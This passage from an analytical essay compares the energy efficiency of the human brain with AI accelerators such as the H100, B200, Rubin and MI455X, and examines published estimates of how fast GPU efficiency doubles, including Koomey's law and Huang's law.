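| AMD MI455X | about 2,000 W | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |

The speeds come from the manufacturers' specifications. NVIDIA publishes figures for a board of eight B200s, so the B200 speeds here are one-eighth of those. The 1,000-watt setting comes from Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes, which also list the 1,400-watt Blackwell Ultra's speed at each precision.

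Power is the less certain input for the newest chips. NVIDIA's Rubin data sheet of June 2026 assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one four-GPU system and marks all its specifications as preliminary. Earlier that year, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported a rating of 2,300 watts, citing an analyst's note that NVIDIA had not confirmed. At that rating, every operations-per-joule figure for Rubin would be 22% lower.

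AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power draw. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, because a full rack of the chips consumes more than 245 kilowatts, while the Tom's Hardware article mentions a projection of 1,700 watts. The older MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* gives its speeds at FP16 and FP4. Its FP8 entry is a quarter of the MI455X's speed, since AMD advertises a fourfold gain.

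At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than Blackwell. It performs 78% more operations per second than a B200 but draws 80% more power, and at 2,300 watts it is about a quarter less efficient. At the lower precisions of FP8 and FP4, Rubin performs 2.2 times as many operations per joule as the B200, or 1.7 times as many at 2,300 watts. Compared with Blackwell Ultra, which NVIDIA had already improved at FP4 alone, the FP4 gain is 1.8-fold, or 1.4-fold at 2,300 watts.

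How much speed a chip gains from lower precision reflects how its maker designed it. Switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles the speed on the H100 and both Blackwell versions, but multiplies it by 4.4 on Rubin and by 4 on the MI455X. Tracking only 16-bit efficiency therefore understates how much the H100's successors have improved on it, since the improvement is about 1.6-fold at 16-bit and 3.4-fold at FP8.

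Published comparisons often exaggerate or hide the change by mixing dense and sparse figures. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by a server manufacturer, lists Rubin's FP4 speed as about 3.3 times that of Blackwell Ultra. It divides Rubin's sparse figure of 50 petaFLOP/s by Blackwell Ultra's dense figure of 15. The ratio is 2.3 if both figures are dense (35 to 15) and 2.5 if both are sparse (50 to 20), before allowing for Rubin's higher power. NVIDIA's own data sheet compares sparse Rubin with dense B200 in a chart of AI output per megawatt, and mentions this in a footnote.

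By contrast, Sharma's table in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* overstates the B200's efficiency. It lists the B200 at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J at sparse FP4 and Rubin at about 2.5 × 10^13, which makes the newer chip look less efficient. NVIDIA's specifications put the B200 at 1.8 × 10^13 and Rubin between 2.2 × 10^13 and 2.8 × 10^13, depending on its power.

### Precision

Lower precision saves energy by reducing both the work of multiplication and the amount of data to move. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the digits cuts its work to about a quarter. The savings on a whole chip are smaller, because some of its circuits do the same work at any precision. In the table, going from FP16 to FP4 multiplies efficiency by 4 on the B200, 6 on Blackwell Ultra and nearly 9 on Rubin, which is two to three doublings.

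Whether 4-bit operations are good enough depends on how much rounding reduces accuracy. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so NVIDIA's NVFP4 format divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor that stretches the sixteen values to fit it. Another factor applies to the whole array. The block's scale factor adds half a bit per number, so each number takes about 4.5 bits, and the format cuts memory use by a factor of 3.5 compared with FP16 instead of 4. NVIDIA reports that accuracy is often within 1% of FP8.

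4.5 bits happens to be close to the 4.7 bits that one study found in the strength of a synapse, so FP4 is a defensible choice for storing synaptic weights. This match is weaker evidence about the rest of the computation, because a neuron adds up many inputs and small rounding errors can accumulate in the sum. Even the first Tensor Cores could multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in 32 bits. Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits is still the safer choice, and it gives Rubin 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

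FP64, the format that most scientific simulations use, is at the other end of the scale. The H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s at FP64 on its Tensor Cores, or 9.6 × 10^10 FLOP/J, which is one-fifteenth of its efficiency at FP16. Later chips are less efficient at FP64. Blackwell Ultra reaches only 1.3 teraFLOP/s, or about 9 × 10^8 FLOP/J, because NVIDIA used the space on the chip for other formats. Blackwell Ultra's efficiency varies by a factor of more than 11,000 between FP64 and FP4, which is about as wide as Carlsmith's whole range for the brain.

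A chip's speed can also differ between number formats with the same number of bits. Blackwell Ultra performs 5 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 0.165 petaOP/s with 8-bit integers, a factor of 30 difference. The earlier B200 runs both at the same speed.

### Rated power

The power on a data sheet is a design limit chosen by the maker. Raising a chip's clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, which makes power grow faster than speed. NVIDIA also sells a version of the H100, the H100 NVL, with a power limit of 350 to 400 watts. Its dense FP16 speed is 836 teraFLOP/s. At 400 watts, it has 84% of the standard H100's speed on 57% of the power. That gives 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J, about 48% more than the standard H100, from the same generation of chip. Similarly, the 1,200-watt version of Blackwell is 11% faster at FP8 than the 1,000-watt version, with a 20% higher power limit.

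Buyers of AI chips generally accept the lost efficiency. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA might raise Rubin's power limit by 500 watts because customers need fewer GPUs if each is faster, which reduces the traffic between them. A higher limit also lets the manufacturer sell chips that would fail at a lower voltage. The published figures therefore understate how many operations per joule the silicon could achieve in a product designed for efficiency. In October 2024 Epoch AI found that the most efficient chip at FP16 was Meta's in-house MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Two years later, Rubin is only slightly more efficient at that precision.

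A chip also draws less than its rated power under lighter workloads. Dividing a workload's actual speed by the rated power therefore underestimates efficiency, while dividing the peak speed by the power drawn in light use overestimates it. Calculating sustained efficiency requires speed and power measured during the same run.

### Memory traffic and sustained use

A GPU reaches its peak only if numbers arrive as fast as it can use them. The H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. To sustain 989.5 teraFLOP/s, it must perform 295 operations for every byte it reads, or about 590 for every 16-bit number. Rubin, which can read 22 × 10^12 bytes per second, must perform about 800 operations for every 4-bit number to reach its FP4 peak.

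Large matrix multiplications can meet this requirement because each number is used in many products, and the chip can keep it near its arithmetic units between uses. If the H100 instead used each 16-bit number from memory in only one multiply-add, it would perform 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. At 700 watts, that is about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/J, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because idle arithmetic units draw less power. A program that uses each weight as rarely as the brain uses a synapse would come close to this worst case, unless it ran many copies at once and shared the weights between them, as services that run language models do.

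Del Sozzo and colleagues find that computing power grew much faster than memory bandwidth in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare exception because its bandwidth is 2.9 times its predecessor's. It is an exception at FP16, where arithmetic speed only doubled, but at FP8 and FP4 the speed quadrupled, so each operation has less bandwidth than before.

Other parts of the chip can also delay the matrix units. Language models calculate exponentials to set how much weight each earlier word gets. This step could delay the rest of the computation, so NVIDIA doubled its rate in Blackwell Ultra, which can calculate one exponential for about every 1,400 FLOP at its FP4 peak.

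As a result, a new chip can improve much more at its peak than in use. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) expects a Rubin rack to run most workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack without special tuning. Rubin's power limit is 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. If the power of the whole rack rises in the same proportion, it would do between 10% less and 55% more work per joule. chuanli11 made this forecast in January, before the chips shipped, and labels it a hypothesis.

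Sharma assumes a sustained efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/J. This is roughly an order of magnitude below manufacturers' peak figures, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time. The assumption can be checked against data centres' power use.

### The rest of the data centre

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in a leading AI data centre running at full load. The other parts of the servers, such as CPUs and the links between chips, raise the power by a factor of 1.53. Network switches and management computers raise it by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion by another 1.4:

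1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The first two factors come from specifications for one Blackwell system, and the third from averages across sites. Actual data centres differ, partly because the efficiency of cooling equipment varies by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 when it estimates the power needed by all AI chips sold.

Individual systems give broadly similar results. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists a maximum power of 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, or 1,790 watts for each 1,000-watt GPU. The server's FP4 efficiency is 5 × 10^12 FLOP/J, compared with 9 × 10^12 for the chip alone. xAI's Colossus performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 300 megawatts, or 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP/J at 16 bits, a little under half the H100's figure.

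NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt Rubin site is much more optimistic, with 40,000 GPUs and 2,500 watts for each, including overhead. At FP8 the site's peak is 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J for the whole facility. But the GPUs alone would use 92 megawatts at 2,300 watts each, or 72 megawatts at 1,800 watts. With Epoch AI's figure for overhead, 100 megawatts would support about 23,000 GPUs at 1,800 watts each. NVIDIA's plan seems to depend on much lower overhead, or on the GPUs rarely all drawing their maximum power at once. In the latter case, they could not all run at peak speed.

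These overheads make Sharma's 10^12 FLOP/J look reasonable for current hardware. Including its share of the data centre's power lowers a B200's efficiency at FP16 from 2.25 × 10^12 to 9 × 10^11 FLOP/J, even if it runs at peak speed. At FP8 it would reach 10^12 FLOP/J at 54% of its peak speed, and Rubin would reach it at 25%.

It is less clear that a comparison with the brain should include this overhead, because the brain also relies on the heart to pump its blood, the lungs to supply its oxygen and the gut to process its fuel. The whole body uses about 100 watts, five times as much as the brain. Counting overhead on both sides multiplies the machine's power by 2.44 and the brain's by 5, which halves the gap. Counting overhead only for the computer is the least favourable comparison for the computer, and it widens the gap by 1.3 doublings.

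### Supercomputers

Supercomputer rankings are the best-known source of measured efficiencies. Each machine solves a huge set of linear equations at FP64, and its operators report the speed it sustained. The Green500 list ranks machines by that speed per watt. By Sharma's figures, the American supercomputer El Capitan achieves 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP/J. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the November TOP500, performs 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 42.2 megawatts, or 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP/J.

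These figures are 24 to 27 times lower than the H100's peak at FP16. Most of the difference comes from precision, since the H100's peak at FP64 is only 9.6 × 10^10 operations per joule. The rest comes from measuring a real calculation on a whole machine. The figures are reliable, but they are relevant to physics simulations rather than to the brain. Nothing in the brain seems to need sixteen decimal digits of precision, and a brain target based on 8-bit operations should not be divided by an efficiency measured at 64 bits.

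### The gap

The table gives the gap, G, for three brain compute estimates, with 20 watts for the brain and 1,800 watts for Rubin.

| Brain compute estimate | H100, FP16 peak | Rubin, FP8 peak | Rubin, FP4 peak | Sustained, 10^12 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 36 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 3,600 | 510 | 260 | 5,000 |

At the middle estimate, the four gaps equal 5.2, 2.4, 1.4 and 5.6 doublings. The brain estimates are a hundredfold apart, so moving up or down a row changes each gap by 6.6 doublings, more than switching between chip figures does. At the low estimate, even the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, is more efficient than the brain.

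At FP8, one Rubin GPU performs 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which matches the computing speed of 17.5 brains at the middle estimate, but it draws as much power as 90 brains. Dividing 90 by 17.5 gives the gap of 5.1 in the FP8 column, so the GPU uses about 103 watts for each brain's worth of computing.

The sustained column is in principle the fairest comparison, because the brain target is also a sustained figure, based on average firing rates and the power the brain actually uses. Using a chip's peak would compare the brain's ordinary performance with the chip's maximum. But the sustained column is also the least certain, because it relies on an assumed efficiency that ignores differences between chips. Rubin at FP8, running at half its peak speed and including the data centre's overhead, would sustain about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J, leaving a gap of a factor of 25. Without the overhead, the gap would be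 about a factor of 10.

### Why published gaps disagree

NIST's comparison of the brain with the supercomputer Frontier finds the brain a million times more energy efficient, while the middle estimate of the brain's computation makes it 36 times more efficient than an H100. The difference comes from two choices. NIST puts the brain at 10^18 operations per second instead of 10^15, a factor of 1,000. It also uses Frontier's efficiency of 5 × 10^10 FLOP/J at FP64, which is about 1/28 of the H100's at FP16. Both hardware figures are accurate. Multiplying 36 by 1,000 and by 28 gives about a million.

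Bor-Sung Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, puts the brain's efficiency at 4 × 10^16 operations per joule. At 20 watts, this implies 8 × 10^17 operations per second, which is close to NIST's exaflop and 800 times Carlsmith's middle value. By this estimate, the brain is about 28,000 times as efficient as the H100 at FP16 and about 2,000 times as efficient as Rubin at FP4. These gaps differ from those in the middle row of the table almost entirely because Liang's estimate for the brain is higher.

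Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than present hardware in sustained use. But the inputs, a brain running at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 watts and hardware at 10^12 FLOP/J, imply a gap of 50 to 5,000 times, or 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. The range reflects only uncertainty about the brain, since Sharma holds hardware efficiency fixed. Extending the brain estimate down to Carlsmith's low end of 10^13 FLOP/s would make the range include parity. Sharma also estimates that matching one 20-watt cortex would take several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware. That is consistent with the low end of the gap, which implies 1,000 watts, but the high end implies 100,000.

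The calculation in Jesse Hoogland's 2022 essay *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s but divides it by the energy in a normal diet. About 100 watts of food gives 10^-13 joules per FLOP. For the computer, Hoogland uses Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs that performs 450 petaFLOP/s on 30 megawatts. The essay gives this as 10^-11.5 joules per FLOP and concludes that computers need almost 500 times as much energy as people. These two numbers do not agree with each other, or with the inputs:

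3 × 10^7 W ÷ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s = 6.7 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP

The correct ratio is about 670. Using the brain's own 20 watts instead of the body's 100 raises it to 3,300, and then using the H100 instead of Fugaku lowers it to the familiar 36.

The slip also led to an error in the discussion below the essay. One participant calculated the efficiency of the A100, the GPU before the H100, from a speed of 624 teraFLOP/s and a power of 250 watts, and concluded that it was about one order of magnitude more efficient than Fugaku. With Fugaku's real efficiency of 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/J, the A100 is 170 times as efficient. The A100's speed here again assumes sparsity, and using its dense speed of 312 teraFLOP/s would halve that ratio.

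Hoogland closes the remaining gap by tracing both energy supplies back to sunlight. Plants capture about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and eating animals that ate the plants loses another factor of ten. Solar panels capture more than 20%. By this accounting, human food is 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than electricity, which makes people and Fugaku roughly equal in energy efficiency. A commenter objected that the gut's inefficiency shouldn't count against the brain, or the solar panel's against the processor. The adjustment may be useful for comparing the land or sunlight needed to support a worker and a machine, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of the parity date, which depends on the joules that reach the brain and the chip.

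## How fast GPU energy efficiency has been doubling

Published estimates of the doubling time for operations per joule range from 1.57 to 3 years. Over a decade, efficiency would rise 83-fold with the shortest doubling time but only tenfold with the longest. The estimates disagree mainly because researchers count different things as progress. Since 2012, GPUs have gained most of their efficiency from smaller number formats and from special units for matrix arithmetic. Recent estimates that include such gains are 2 years or less, while those that leave them out are between 2.3 and 3 years.

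### Estimating a doubling time

When efficiency doubles at a steady rate, it grows by the same percentage every year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line:

E(t) = a × e^(bt)

ln E(t) = ln a + bt

Here E(t) is the efficiency in year t, a sets the starting level and b is the slope. Researchers plot the logarithm of each chip's efficiency against its release year and choose the line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points. After one doubling time D, efficiency is twice as high, so e^(bD) = 2 and

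D = ln 2 ÷ b ≈ 0.693 ÷ b

For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 efficiency of NVIDIA's top data-centre GPUs grew by 55.4% a year. The slope is ln 1.554 = 0.441, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.441 = 1.57 years.

Makers calculate peak speeds from a boost clock that a chip can sustain only briefly, and a chip's rated power is often about two-thirds of its maximum draw. If this exaggerates every chip's efficiency by the same factor, it doesn't change the estimated doubling time. But new chips probably fall further short of their peak speeds than old ones did, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. If so, the estimated doubling time is too short.

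Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate 90% confidence intervals from the scatter of the chips around the line. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) uses bootstrapping, which here means fitting a line to each of 1,000 random samples from its list of chips and reporting the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. Both methods estimate how much the answer might change with a different sample of similar chips. Neither accounts for the choice of which chips and numerical precision to include, the possibility that growth was never steady, or anything that happens after the last data point. The line for NVIDIA's top chips accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency, but this close fit isn't much reassurance because almost any series that climbs a thousandfold will fit a rising line well.

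### Computers since 1946

Koomey, Berard and colleagues estimated in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011) that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946. They studied machines ranging from ENIAC to laptops and servers, and divided the computations each could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus.

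Energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years among the vacuum-tube machines of 1946 to 1958 and every 1.52 years among personal computers from 1975 to 2009, with slower growth in between. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes, the most efficient new computers did about a hundred times as much work per joule as the least efficient. Scatter of that size makes little difference to the slope of a trend spanning 63 years and 40 doublings. Koomey and colleagues expected the trend to continue and thought engineers could speed it up.

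The doubling had already slowed. Koomey reanalyzed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Newer figures from AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this slower trend almost exactly. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, the period when engineers could shrink transistors without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. The original fit missed the slowdown because only nine of its 63 years came after 2000.

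Koomey also found that efficiency in typical use was improving faster than efficiency at peak output. Most laptops and office servers are usually idle, so their makers could save a lot of energy by improving standby modes. Better standby modes matter much less for AI chips, which owners try to keep busy.

In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) tested the 1.57-year doubling trend, known as Koomey's law, on supercomputers. They found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. According to the AlphaGalileo news release *the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months*, their data covered 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500 list.

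The supercomputer estimate has two advantages. It uses sustained speeds, and all of them are at FP64, so smaller number formats could not have contributed to the efficiency gains. But it includes gains from the industry's move from CPUs to GPUs, which builders can't repeat. By June 2025, the five fastest machines all used GPUs.

### GPUs and other AI chips

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years (interval 2.7 to 3.3) across 43 chips common in AI research. It found a doubling time of 2.7 years for a much larger set of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of which were not used much for AI. Both estimates use FP32 arithmetic on a chip's ordinary cores. NVIDIA's L40 was the most efficient AI chip by that measure, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP/J. The H100 reaches about a third of that, because its designers gave so much of the chip to lower-precision matrix units.

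In 2024, Epoch AI published a faster rate of 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years, for only the leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026) still gives roughly 40%.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and separately analysed the top performer of each year. The top performers' FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year and their rated power by 8.6%. Their efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.687 ÷ 1.086 = 1.55 a year, which gives the 1.57-year doubling time. This matches Koomey's original figure only by coincidence.

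The number of bytes the same chips could read from memory per joule grew much more slowly, by 19.4% a year, doubling every 3.92 years. Even this rate includes a jump in 2016, when NVIDIA's adoption of high-bandwidth memory more than doubled the memory speed of its best data-centre GPUs. A program that uses each stored weight only once, as a synapse does, would become more energy-efficient at about this slower rate.

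| Source | Machines | Period | Measure | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues | Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | Computations at full load | 1.57 |
| Koomey | The later machines in the same data | From 2000 | Computations at full load | 2.6 |
| Prieto and colleagues | Supercomputers | 2008–2023 | FP64, sustained | 2.29 |
| Epoch AI | 43 AI chips | 2010–2023 | FP32, peak | 3.0 |
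| Epoch AI | Leading GPUs and TPUs | To 2024 | Peak | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA's top GPU each year | 2007–2025 | FP16, peak | 1.57 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA's top GPU each year | 2007–2025 | Memory bandwidth | 3.92 |

### Why the estimates differ

The difference between doubling times of 1.57 and 3.0 years is too large to be random scatter. Most of it comes from the shift to lower numerical precision and the introduction of Tensor Cores in 2017.

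NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the earlier chips. Their FP16 line therefore starts with 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores, then switches to 16-bit arithmetic on the same type of core, and later to 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores. They estimate that the two switches raised speed by roughly an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's 3.0-year estimate excludes both gains because it is based only on FP32 speeds on ordinary cores.

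Removing this jump brings the two estimates close together. The oldest chip in the NVIDIA series, the Tesla C870 of 2007, performs 2.0 × 10^9 FLOP/J. The B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra rated at 1,100 watts, reaches 2.05 × 10^12, a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings in 18 years. Dividing by ten to remove the effect of the format change and the Tensor Cores leaves a hundredfold gain, or 6.7 doublings. That gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, the same as Epoch AI found for GPUs in general.

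The calculation also shows that the 1.57-year doubling time is too short. Efficiency doubled ten times in 18 years, or once every 1.8 years, but the fitted line rises by 11.5 doublings over that period. Fitting a line exaggerates a jump halfway through the data. If efficiency is flat except for one jump in the middle, the fitted line rises by one and a half times the height of the jump. The Tensor Cores arrived almost exactly halfway through the period, so the regression overstates their effect.

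Del Sozzo and colleagues treat ordinary cores and Tensor Cores as one series because the two compete for space on the chip. A designer can fit more of one by removing some of the other, and separate trend lines would hide this tradeoff. This is a good argument for pooling them in a history of what buyers could get, but a weaker one for extending the pooled line into the future, because that line includes a one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

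Energy efficiency grew by about 55% a year across all 102 NVIDIA GPUs, about the same rate as for the top performers alone. FP16 speed grew more slowly across the full set, at 62.3% a year, but so did rated power, at 4.6% a year, and the two differences nearly cancel.

Including more makers has a larger effect. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year across chips from many makers, including Huawei, Baidu and Intel. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize this approach because it counts a rarely used chip as much as one that is common in data centres. But a study of NVIDIA alone can miss efficient chips from other companies, such as Meta's MTIA. Epoch AI's growth rates for speed and efficiency also cover different sets of chips, since its figure of 40% a year for efficiency applies only to leading chips. If both rates applied to the same chips, power per chip would have been falling,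 but it has been rising.

### Where the gains came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, breaks down a thousandfold gain in the speed of the company's GPUs over ten years into estimated multipliers for four kinds of improvement.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
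| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |

In Dally's examples, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication on a 45-nanometre process takes 3.7 picojoules, a 16-bit one takes 1.1, and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2. The 8-bit operation is therefore about 18 times as efficient as the 32-bit one, close to the factor of 16 in the table.

Complex instructions save energy by reducing overhead. Before a chip does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it needs. In Dally's example, these steps take about 30 picojoules. A simple 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. A Tensor Core instruction performs a whole block of multiply-adds, which together take 110 picojoules, so the overhead falls to about a quarter of the useful work. The total energy for each unit of arithmetic falls about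 17-fold. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy still used.

The manufacturing process contributed much less. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on NVIDIA's blog, says the company's move from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one during the decade gained a factor of only 2.5. On its own, this would double performance every 7.6 years. Koomey and colleagues had identified smaller transistors as the main reason efficiency improved in earlier decades, so the source of progress has changed even where the rate looks similar.

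These factors describe speed, not efficiency. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200 and reports that speed rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, while efficiency rose 1,250-fold. By then the gain from number formats had reached 32-fold, because the B200 can use FP4, and the gain from the manufacturing process was threefold. The new list also includes a factor of two for larger chips, which raise speed but not efficiency because they also draw more power.

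A 1,250-fold gain in 12 years implies a doubling time of 1.2 years. Dividing out the factor of 64 from number formats and sparsity leaves a gain of about 20-fold, or a doubling time of 2.8 years. The second estimate is rough because the factors other than chip size multiply to 2,400, about twice the efficiency gain that Dally gives, so some of them must have increased speed more than efficiency.

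Liang estimates that FP16 efficiency rose about 100-fold from 2012 to 2025. That is 6.6 doublings in 13 years, or about one every two years, in line with Epoch AI's rate for leading chips. Chip specifications support this estimate. NVIDIA's K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 teraFLOP/s on 235 watts, or 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP/J, and the 1,400-watt version of Blackwell Ultra is 107 times as efficient.

Like NVIDIA's series, this comparison starts at 32 bits and includes the arrival of Tensor Cores. Dividing by ten to remove those changes leaves a tenfold gain in 13 years, a doubling time of almost four years. GPUs improved much faster before 2012. The K20X was eight times as efficient as the C870 from five years earlier, and neither change contributed to that gain. The underlying rate of improvement has therefore probably slowed, and an average that goes back to 2007 may overstate the current rate.

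### Huang's law

Huang's law is the claim that GPU performance on AI grows much faster than Moore's law predicts. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named it after Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. In the version Huang presented in 2024, performance doubled every 0.8 years, rising a thousandfold in eight years from 19 teraFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 for the B200.

The P100's speed is measured at FP16, while the B200's is measured at FP4 and assumes sparsity. The B200 also draws up to 1,000 watts, four times as much as the version of the P100 whose speed is used here, and it has Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked. On NVIDIA's V100, which has both Tensor Cores and ordinary cores, the Tensor Cores are about four times as fast at 16 bits. The table removes these differences one at a time.

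| Comparison of the P100 and B200 | Gain in eight years | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| As Huang presented it | 1,050 | 0.8 |
| Without sparsity | 530 | 0.9 |
| With 16-bit numbers on both | 130 | 1.1 |
| Per watt | 33 | 1.6 |
| Without the gain from Tensor Cores | 8 | 2.6 |

Huang's law is therefore roughly right about the headline speed of NVIDIA's chips, but about three times too fast as an estimate of how quickly the energy needed for a fixed kind of operation falls. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the law is based on only five GPUs or chip designs. They also consider it implausible, for physical and practical reasons, that number formats can keep shrinking. Dally is more optimistic and expects further gains from new number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits.

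If 8 bits are enough to match the brain's operations, a comparison with the brain should include the savings from moving to 8 bits, but a calculation of the parity date should count them only once. A gap measured at FP8 or FP4 already includes the gain from moving to that format. Combining that gap with a doubling time of 0.8 or 1.57 years would assume that similar gains continue as formats shrink to two bits, then one, and then less. The calculation should instead use a doubling time for a fixed precision, with Tensor Cores already in place. The estimates above put this at about 2.5 to 3 years, or closer to 4 if the period since 2012 is the better guide.

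### Testing the method on its own past

Suppose that a forecaster in 2000 had extended the 1.57-year trend to 2023. The forecast would have been a gain of

2^(23 ÷ 1.57) ≈ 25,700

At the 2.6-year doubling time that Koomey later found, the gain was

2^(23 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 460

The forecast is too high by a factor of about 56, or 5.8 doublings. It implied that computers would reach their 2023 efficiency in late 2013, about nine years early. More than half a century of data supported the trend at the time, and no confidence interval around the slope would have indicated that the trend would change.

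This test compares two trend lines, and the data behind the slower one end in 2016. Supercomputers allow a test against measurements for the whole period. From 2008 to 2023, the 1.57-year trend predicts a 750-fold gain in efficiency. The doubling time Prieto and colleagues measured gives a 94-fold gain, so the forecast is eight times too high. An error of three doublings in 15 years is less dramatic, but a forecaster using the best published estimate of the time would have made it. In 2011, about a decade after the slowdown began, Koomey and colleagues still expected efficiency to double every year and a half.

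Extrapolation can also underestimate future efficiency. At Epoch AI's FP32 doubling time of 3.0 years, efficiency would have risen 20-fold from 2012 to 2025. Chips gained about 100-fold at FP16, because engineers found improvements that the FP32 trend doesn't include. Extrapolating a fixed-precision trend today means assuming that nothing comparable to the Tensor Core will appear before parity. Underestimates from missing such inventions won't reliably offset overestimates from missing a slowdown in transistor scaling, because the inventions and the slowdown have different causes.

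### Chips released in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how well the published trends are holding up by comparing them with two of the newest chips, NVIDIA's Rubin and AMD's MI455X. The projections start from the H100, which came out in September 2022, and extend to late 2026 using three doubling times. All figures are in 10^12 FLOP/J.

| | FP16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, doubling every 1.57 years | 8.3 | 16.5 |
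| Forecast, doubling every 2 years | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Forecast, doubling every 3 years | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| NVIDIA Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| AMD MI455X at about 2,000 W | 2.5 | 10 |

At FP16, both chips fall below all three trend lines. Rubin has about a quarter of the efficiency that the 1.57-year trend predicts and about 60% of what the 3-year trend predicts. From the H100 to Rubin, FP16 efficiency rose at a rate that would double it about every six years.

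The 2025 chips had already fallen behind the trend at FP16. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the B300 matches the B200's FP16 speed but has a 10% higher power rating, so efficiency fell in a year when it would have had to rise 55% to keep up with their trend. AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than the B300 at FP16 but drew 27% more power. The MI455X is about 40% more efficient than the MI355X, which matches a year's progress on Epoch AI's trend, though from a low starting point.

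At FP8, by contrast, Rubin and the MI455X come within 15% of the 2-year line and are well above the 3-year line. Even if Rubin draws 2,300 watts, its efficiency of 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J is still slightly above the 3-year line. If each chip uses the smallest format it supports (FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin), efficiency rises sevenfold from the H100 to Rubin, a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

The split suggests that designers have been moving chip area and power from 16-bit arithmetic to lower precisions. Some of the FP8 gain came from this shift, which can continue only while there is 16-bit hardware left to cut. The FP8 trend therefore probably overstates how fast arithmetic as a whole is becoming more efficient.

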